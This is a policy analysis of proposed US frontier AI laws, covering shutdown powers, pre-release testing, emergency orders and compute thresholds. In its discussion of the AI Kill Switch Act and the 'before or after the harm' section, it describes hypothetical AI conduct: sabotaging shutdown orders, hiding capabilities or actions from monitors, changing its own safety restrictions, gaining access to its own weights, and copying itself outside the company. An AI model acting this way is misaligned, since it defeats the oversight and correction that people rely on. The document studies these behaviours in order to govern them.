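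The framework goes well beyond safety. It would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and it would reserve board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. It doesn't define an "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter. Requiring an act of Congress for each large company is also a serious practical weakness. Congress has not passed any frontier AI law, and a company with a strong safety record could lose its right to operate because of an unrelated political dispute.

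### Government testing before release

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing in July. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is meant to improve how the country tracks and processes AI incidents and risks. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, it would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public registry of frontier models and incident databases. Developers would have to give their models' weights to the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence agency, before release. PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee.

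Before the November midterms, Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* links the push for regulation to AI executives' warnings about rogue agents and to voters' anxiety. Schatz argued in an October interview that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The new bill's title suggests that Warner was building on his July bill, which already combined a risk board with security testing. The July bill is therefore a useful guide to his approach, but the new one may not have the same deadlines and fines.

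In the House, Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would have the Commerce Department coordinate with the NSA and the Defense Department to write rules for mandatory NSA reviews. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called only for a voluntary program.

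| | Warner's July bill | Gottheimer–Lawler bill | Trump's executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is access compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who receives access | NSA | NSA | Federal government |
| Length of access | At least 21 days before release | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Enforcement | Fine of at least $100,000 a day | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | None |

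A Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board would reportedly give federal reviewers 45 days of access before release, longer than Warner's minimum. But officials also need the power to act on what they find, and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill doesn't provide it.

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would require developers to give the NSA each model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If they recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before release. This requirement comes close to licensing, which the June executive order expressly did not authorize.

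As a safeguard for developers, the bill also lets them release a model if the government doesn't finish the required process on time. The Romney group's 2024 bill would likewise have allowed a release unless officials acted. A deadline stops the NSA from blocking a product through delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. The bill makes this more likely by requiring another review after each substantial modification. Developers update their models often, so a broad reading of "substantial" could leave reviewers with more work than they can finish in 30 or even 60 days.

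Warner's July bill relies on fines, which would continue for as long as the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk. The minimum for a full year is $36.5 million, or about 0.7% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. That is a weak deterrent unless the fines rise well above the minimum. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a minimum ten times as high. A company that runs its model on its own servers could stop Warner's fine by withdrawing the model, but a developer that had published the weights couldn't, so on PolicyRisk's description its fine might never end.

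Gottheimer argued that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearance argument is strong for weapons risks but weaker for a model's tendency to deceive its developer or escape control, which outside researchers can study without classified information. The capacity argument also applies to the government, because a mandatory program would need many more expert testers than a voluntary one.

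### Cantwell's framework and the SAFE AI outline

Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair when her party takes control in January. In October she released what Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls a comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. It includes prompt reporting of safety incidents. On the same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Lawsuits are the usual way to enforce a duty of care, but they compensate victims only after the harm, and few companies could pay for a catastrophe.

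Cantwell had already argued at a July hearing that the federal government must lead the testing of models, drawing on the National Laboratories and on experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her approach would spread the work more widely than the two bills that rely on the NSA. Biologists at a national laboratory could judge better than an intelligence agency whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Congress would still need to decide which agency makes the final judgment when specialists disagree.

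Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists the bill's main duties for frontier developers as safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency. The government could impose civil penalties for violations and would have emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement doesn't name the agency that would hold these powers. Beyer said the three were still seeking expert advice on the bill's text and working with the relevant committees.

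These duties largely match those in the FRONTIER Act. Maloy added that developers should show they have "done their homework" before a system is widely used, and that the bill would have outsiders check their work. The announcement leaves open whether the outsiders would be government testers or private auditors, and whether a developer would have to wait for their conclusions.

The emergency power is also narrower than the review in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill. If testers found that a model gave useful help with building a biological weapon, but nobody was known to be planning an attack, that bill would let the NSA recommend a fix and hold up the release until the developer made it. Under the SAFE AI outline, officials would first have to decide whether the danger was immediate. A narrow power is harder to abuse, and the sponsors promise due process for companies. But relying on this power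 alone would raise Fathom's concern about the FRONTIER Act, that the government needs to be able to act earlier.

Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That month, Beyer and two colleagues launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus plans to help write bills, investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

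## Which proposals would let the government stop or ban a model?

The SAFE AI outline would let officials stop a dangerous model in an emergency, but its sponsors haven't published the details. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after an incident. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that threatens an imminent catastrophe. A draft bill from Anthropic would leave the decision to a federal judge. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced models.

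### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to write a rule requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference, the process of running a trained model to produce outputs
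- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

Officials would have to order the company to use the switch it maintains, because the bill, despite its name, would not give the government one.

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill has four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
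- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

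Events during structured testing don't count as covered incidents. Only the unintended-conduct category requires any harm, so an agent that hid one trivial action from a monitoring program would cause one.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, after determining that the incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any of the four actions in the shutdown rule, or other actions. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Homeland Security would then check that the company had obeyed, inspecting its premises if necessary.

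A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

The bill doesn't limit how long an order lasts or require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. A company that repaired its model in the fourth month would be too late to challenge the order in court, and the bill wouldn't require the Secretary to review the repair. An expiry date would fix this by ending the order even if the Secretary did nothing.

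The 15-day reporting deadline is also too long for an emergency power. The Secretary can't issue an order without knowing about the incident, and the developer is often the only one who knows. The FRONTIER Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, which include a duty to obey orders. Only companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology would be covered. For a company at that threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, the higher fine could be roughly 15 times daily revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year from its model takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the maximum fine out of that revenue. But the Attorney General could also sue for a court order, which few companies would want to defy.

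A clause on minor violations creates a more serious gap, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and a software bug made the off switch fail, a company that fixed the bug three weeks later would have a good argument that it owed nothing, even though the model had kept running the whole time. The clause makes sense for paperwork errors, but Congress could exclude emergency orders from it.

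### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. This standard is much stricter than the AI Kill Switch Act's because it requires a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

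An order could apply to part of a model's use. The Secretary could limit access to certain customers, for example, or keep the model offline until the developer added a specified safeguard. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full written finding. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days.
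2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing at the Commerce Department. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary may issue a final order for 90 days. This requires the written finding, with its factual basis and main reasons.
4. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time based on current facts.

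Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer can request a hearing until 11 March, so the decision is due by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses on 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 14 April, the model can stay suspended until 13 July without a second finding.

Every order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions or the risk was no longer imminent, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's application. A company would therefore know how to get the order lifted, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't guarantee.

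The weak point is the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. If it lapsed without a final order, no court could ever review it on ordinary legal grounds. A company could then lose six weeks of sales to a mistaken order, perhaps during the launch of a new model, with no way to prove the mistake in court.

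After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favors the government.

Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so willfully could also go to prison for up to ten years, which matters most at companies rich enough to absorb the fine. Orders would normally also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

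Under section 8, no other federal official, including the President, could limit a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Another law could authorize such action only if it expressly referred to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills as written, Homeland Security could probably still respond to a past incident, but developers would argue that any order based largely on imminent risk was unenforceable.

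The two bills would otherwise complement each other. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specifically require developers to keep a working off switch, and an order to stop a model is of little use if the company can't carry it out. Lieu's bill does require one, and Congress could combine that requirement with the FRONTIER Act's rules on findings, time limits and lifting orders.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to get a judge's approval before it could stop a model. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, which would give officials some evidence to take to court.

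| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not public |
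| Review | Request to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | Commerce hearing; district court after a final order | Judge rules before any order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | Not public |

Under both the FRONTIER Act and the plan discussed in the Senate talks, the government would have acted first and the company could have sued afterwards. Anthropic's draft would instead make the government go to court before acting. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to stop, but the idea is still worth considering. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, so this step need not cause weeks of delay. The harder problem is that the judge would have to decide whether a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, probably while experts from the company and the government disagreed.

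### Before or after the harm

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act have different triggers for government action. For example, a coding agent might change its own safety restrictions while working for a customer, who notices and stops it before it does any damage. Homeland Security could issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the agent's behavior fits the bill's definition of loss of control. Commerce could do nothing under the FRONTIER Act unless it had evidence that the model was about to contribute to a catastrophe.

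In the other case, researchers discover that a popular chatbot gives useful new help with making a pathogen, but nobody has tried to make one. The AI Kill Switch Act's emergency power wouldn't apply, because no covered incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act might apply, depending on whether the Secretary considered the danger "impending". Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would also have to decide whether the danger was imminent, and the chatbot's developer would probably argue that it wasn't until someone was planning an attack.

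Lieu's bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, when there is a credible risk of an incident. But the Secretary could order companies to use those measures only after an incident, which for biological weapons could mean after people had died.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban a class of models without requiring officials to wait for an incident or show that a disaster was close. Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee.

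The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that an ordinary chatbot met this definition, since chatbots can already translate, summarize, write code and answer exam questions about as well as many people. The definition also covered systems that could easily be modified to reach that level and systems capable of disempowering humanity.

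When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the ban covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Their release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of such a capability. The new wording is better than the earlier version, but the release doesn't specify whether a system must outperform an average person or the best experts. Using an average person as the benchmark would make the ban far broader, because an average person can't read most of the world's languages or prove a theorem.

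Because the ban covers development as well as deployment, developers would also have to predict how capable a model will be before they train it, which they may not be able to do. The Standard reports that people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness usually requires ignoring a known risk, so this penalty makes some allowance for developers who could not predict a model's capabilities. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

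The pause is a separate measure that would affect many more models, because it would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in the other bills. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that hadn't yet been released. Models already released could apparently stay on the market, but the rule against modification, read literally, would stop a company from retraining one to repair a dangerous flaw.

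The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted to end it could fill the department with people willing to write weak rules quickly. The summaries and press accounts mention no deadline. A fixed date for the rules, with a vote in Congress to extend the pause if the department missed it, would make both tactics harder.

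Once the pause was lifted, advanced models would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an AP report. The proposal therefore includes a form of the licensing that lawmakers had mostly abandoned after 2024. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life, and it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

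Sanders compares AI development to a car heading for a cliff, which needs to brake, not just slow down. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also notes that OpenAI and Meta had said they would halt development if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to these promises. This is a good argument for a binding duty to stop at some level of danger, but a weaker one for an immediate general pause, because the companies promised to stop under certain conditions and the pause would apply to every covered developer whether or not those conditions held.

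The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times. The engineer, speaking for himself, said that the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

Critics worry that slowing American developers would help their foreign rivals. The sponsors respond that the United States should seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to slow development in other countries. But the American pause would begin on enactment, while an agreement could take years. Supporters can reply that other governments have little reason to negotiate a ban with a country that hasn't accepted one itself.

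### Khanna's planned ban on self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a narrower ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI until guardrails exist, according to Crowell & Moring. He had not yet introduced the bill when the firm described it on 18 November.

One advantage of banning a way of building models, rather than banning superintelligence, is that a regulator wouldn't have to measure how intelligent a model is. Inspectors could look at who, or what, made the decisions during development. But Khanna would need to draw a line between an engineer who accepts a few lines of code suggested by a model and a company whose AI systems design the next model without supervision. A ban on any help from AI would stop much ordinary programming. If the ban covered only development with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one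 employee approve everything without reading it.

Casar says his bill with Sanders would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". The phrase suggests that the halt would depend on whether people still do the work, but it doesn't settle cases where people and AI share it. Khanna would also have to specify who decides that adequate guardrails exist, because without a deadline or a named decision-maker, his ban could become permanent by default.

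### Published and stolen weights

An off switch works only on copies that the company controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider how a company makes its weights available when updating the bill's definitions, but it leaves the treatment of downloaded copies to the rules. If the Secretary required companies to be able to stop inference on downloaded copies, companies could no longer publish the weights of covered models. The off switch would not affect downloaded copies if the Secretary required control only over a company's own servers. A company that published weights without running an online service would probably be outside the bill, because the definition covers access through an interface, a hosted service or something similar.

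FRONTIER Act orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A cloud company that hosts the model for the developer would probably have to stop. The order would not bind a stranger who had downloaded or stolen the weights, even though it nominally covers modified versions of the model. The same limit would apply if a model copied itself to a computer outside the company. Lieu's bill could help slightly earlier in that case, because it counts a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as an incident.

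Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, officials could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights if they learned about the danger in time. But the FRONTIER Act lets developers publish their transparency report on the day of release, so the Secretary might have no warning. This is the best practical argument for the approval requirement in the Sanders–Casar bill, though that requirement would not cover weights published abroad, which American users could still download.

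### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown could also cause harm, for example if a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases or a utility uses one to manage repairs. Lieu's bill addresses this by including among its graduated measures the option of moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It would also require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

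These provisions apply when the Secretary writes the rule on off switches. The emergency clause instead requires an order to be proportionate to the *incident*, so an official could comply without considering how the shutdown would affect hospitals. A sensible Secretary would consider this anyway, but it would be easy to add the duty to the emergency clause too.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to weigh disruption either. Partial orders would provide some protection, since the Secretary could suspend a model for the public but let hospitals keep using it while they found a replacement. Each order would also set a timeline for compliance. Neither bill would compensate customers for their losses, so a business that relied on a single model would need its own backup.

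If released models can keep running, the Sanders–Casar pause should cause less immediate disruption than an emergency shutdown. It would cause problems later, as those models aged and companies could not improve or replace them.

### Misuse of the power

An official could use these powers to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. This would be easiest under the AI Kill Switch Act, because minor misbehavior by a model counts as an incident and a large developer might have many such incidents a year. The Secretary could choose which company to act against. The bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials and report to Congress on every order, but it sets no deadline for the report. If the company asked for an order to be reconsidered, the Secretary who issued it would decide the request.

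The FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of any order, and publish final orders and their reasons, subject to redactions. A second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different facts, so the Secretary couldn't keep a model off the market with a series of 45-day orders. The main risk is one unjustified order that lapses before a court can examine it. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days, while they remain in force, would reduce that risk without slowing the government's first response.

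Anthropic's draft gives companies the most protection from a hostile official, who would have to convince a judge before suspending a model. But an official could also misuse the power by declining to use it against a favored company. Under the draft, if Commerce chose not to go to court, no other federal agency could suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order based on imminent catastrophic risk.

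The Sanders–Casar bill would concentrate the most power in a single agency, because the new department would write the rules, approve models and enforce the ban. Sanders replies that a few technology executives already make these decisions and shouldn't write their own rules. That is a reasonable case for public control, but the department would still need deadlines, written reasons and court review like those the FRONTIER Act sets for the Secretary of Commerce.

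## Which models and companies would each proposal cover?

S. 2938 would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's size. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold but adds revenue and spending tests for its heavier duties. The AI Kill Switch Act measures training by its cost in dollars and applies only to companies that already earn a lot from AI. One bill could therefore fully cover a developer that another does not cover.

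### Where the 10^26 figure came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the training, security and safety testing of their most powerful models, and to define which models counted. The threshold was a placeholder that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Secretary set a definition.

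The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also required reports on computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month earlier, the Romney group had put the order's cluster threshold and main model threshold into its bill. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act later kept the model threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says 10^26 has emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny.

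None of these bills kept the executive order's lower compute threshold for biology models. The order would have covered a specialized protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, but none of the bills would. The FRONTIER Act would exclude even a far larger protein-design model, because it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output. The Romney group's bill expressly included models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work, but only above 10^26 operations. Dropping the lower threshold is hard to justify in bills concerned with biological weapons, since a specialized model can be dangerous without being large.

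### How to estimate training compute

For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters (its weights) on every piece of text, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations.

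Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 38% of the 10^26 threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

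| Model | Year | Estimated training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer's published figures |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Developer's published figures |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4 to 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI models. These are older models because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute. Most of the 2026 models probably used more than 10^26 operations, since Grok 3 passed that level in early 2025, but outsiders can't confirm this.

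The formula covers only the first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The FRONTIER Act counts this later work, so a model with 7 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold. S. 2938 doesn't specify whether later training counts, although its wording, "was trained using", could easily include it.

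The sponsor's copy of the FRONTIER Act misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations if read as multiplication. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the intended figure, 10^26.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

S. 2938 defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A small software company that downloaded and substantially retrained a covered model would have the same duties and face the same minimum fine as the laboratory that built it. The Romney group's bill also treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as its developer.

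The FRONTIER Act is less clear. Because the compute of the original training run counts too, if a company spent $5,000 on fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model, the result would also be a frontier model. But the bill covers only a company that "has trained" such a model or started to, and a court could reasonably decide that a little fine-tuning doesn't count as training one. Congress could settle this by counting only the compute the company itself used, or by setting a minimum size for modifications.

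### Cost, revenue and spending

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine those prices. Staff and data costs wouldn't count. But "develop" could be broader than "train", so failed runs and experiments might count.

Comparing the $100 million cost test with the 10^26-operation test requires a few assumptions. If an H100 chip runs at 40% of its full speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. If renting one costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which would make the cost test slightly stricter. If the price per operation halved, it would take more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the cost test loosens automatically as computing gets cheaper.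 The words "would exceed" suggest that a model could drop out of coverage years after its training if the Secretary applied current prices to it.

To be covered, a company that passes the cost test must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and must offer it through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The revenue test would delay coverage of a new company that succeeds suddenly. If its first large model came out in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, the company would not meet the test until January 2028. The bill also covers companies that operate a system built on someone else's model, so it could cover a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model. It exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

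The FRONTIER Act assigns companies to tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. A company must exceed both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold to enter a higher tier. A retailer that trained a frontier model would be in the lowest tier if it had $100 billion in revenue but had spent $900 million on AI. AI spending includes training, security and evaluation, but the definition doesn't mention the cost of running a finished model for customers.

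Revenue and spending by affiliates also count toward these tests. This should stop a large company from avoiding the higher tiers by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary", which leaves out a direct parent if read literally. This is probably a drafting error, since the AI Kill Switch Act's definition includes direct control. Under either bill, a minority investor without control wouldn't be an affiliate, so its revenue wouldn't count.

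The June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, excluded any company with $50 million or less in revenue the previous year. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue minimum for its lowest tier, so it would cover frontier developers with no revenue.

### Three invented developers

The first developer in this comparison is a very large laboratory that sells access to a closed model. The second is a start-up that has raised billions but has few customers. The third publishes its model's weights for download, runs no hosted service, and earns its money from consulting.

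| | Large laboratory | Start-up | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Cost of that compute, on the assumptions above | About $690 million | About $280 million | About $110 million |
| Revenue, past 36 months | $40 billion | $20 million | $900 million |
| AI spending, past 36 months | $50 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue from the model, last calendar year | $18 billion | $15 million | None |
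| **Romney group's bill (2024)** | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **S. 2938** | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **June 2026 draft** | Covered, higher tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Covered, highest tier | Covered, lowest tier | Not covered |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Sanders–Casar pause** | Covered | Covered | Covered |

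The start-up has spent three times the amount needed for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, but it would not need a safety plan or an audit because its revenue is too low. Its model also cost well over the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold, but the company's revenue is far below the level that bill also requires. The revenue requirement is a weakness in both bills, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A revenue test makes sense for sparing companies that can't afford to comply, but a start-up that can spend $3 billion on AI can afford an auditor. The FRONTIER Act could instead place companies in the middle tier based on their spending alone.

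The open-weight developer has used fewer than 10^26 operations to train its model, so most of the bills wouldn't cover it. Adding 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which would put the company in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier and probably under S. 2938 as well. The AI Kill Switch Act still wouldn't apply, because the company doesn't offer the model as a service or earn revenue from it.

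The Sanders–Casar pause applies to all three because its threshold is ten times lower.

### Does the threshold catch the right models?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that supports such thresholds, adds that compute is objective and lets governments intervene early. A capability test has to wait until a model exists. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses a capability test, a classified benchmark of cyber capability, to decide which models qualify for its voluntary reviews.

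The main disadvantage of compute thresholds is that better methods produce the same capability with less compute. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026 to give useful help with making a pathogen, and researchers halve the compute required each year. By 2029, a developer could reach the same capability with 5 × 10^25 operations. That model would be just as dangerous, but neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names better data and new model architectures as other ways to raise capability without more compute. It suggests using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer evaluation.

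Distillation, or training a small model on a larger model's outputs, causes a similar problem. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability while its own training compute stays below the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that about two publicly available models were above 10^26 operations in April 2025, and about 30 were above 10^25. It forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Its median forecast for models above 10^25, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause, is 165.

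These forecasts weaken the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* that a compute threshold imposes little burden because only a few companies train frontier models, each once or twice a year. By 2028, many models trained with more than 10^26 operations could be well behind the frontier. There would be fewer companies than models, though, and the FRONTIER Act's spending tests would still limit its heavier duties to a few of those companies.

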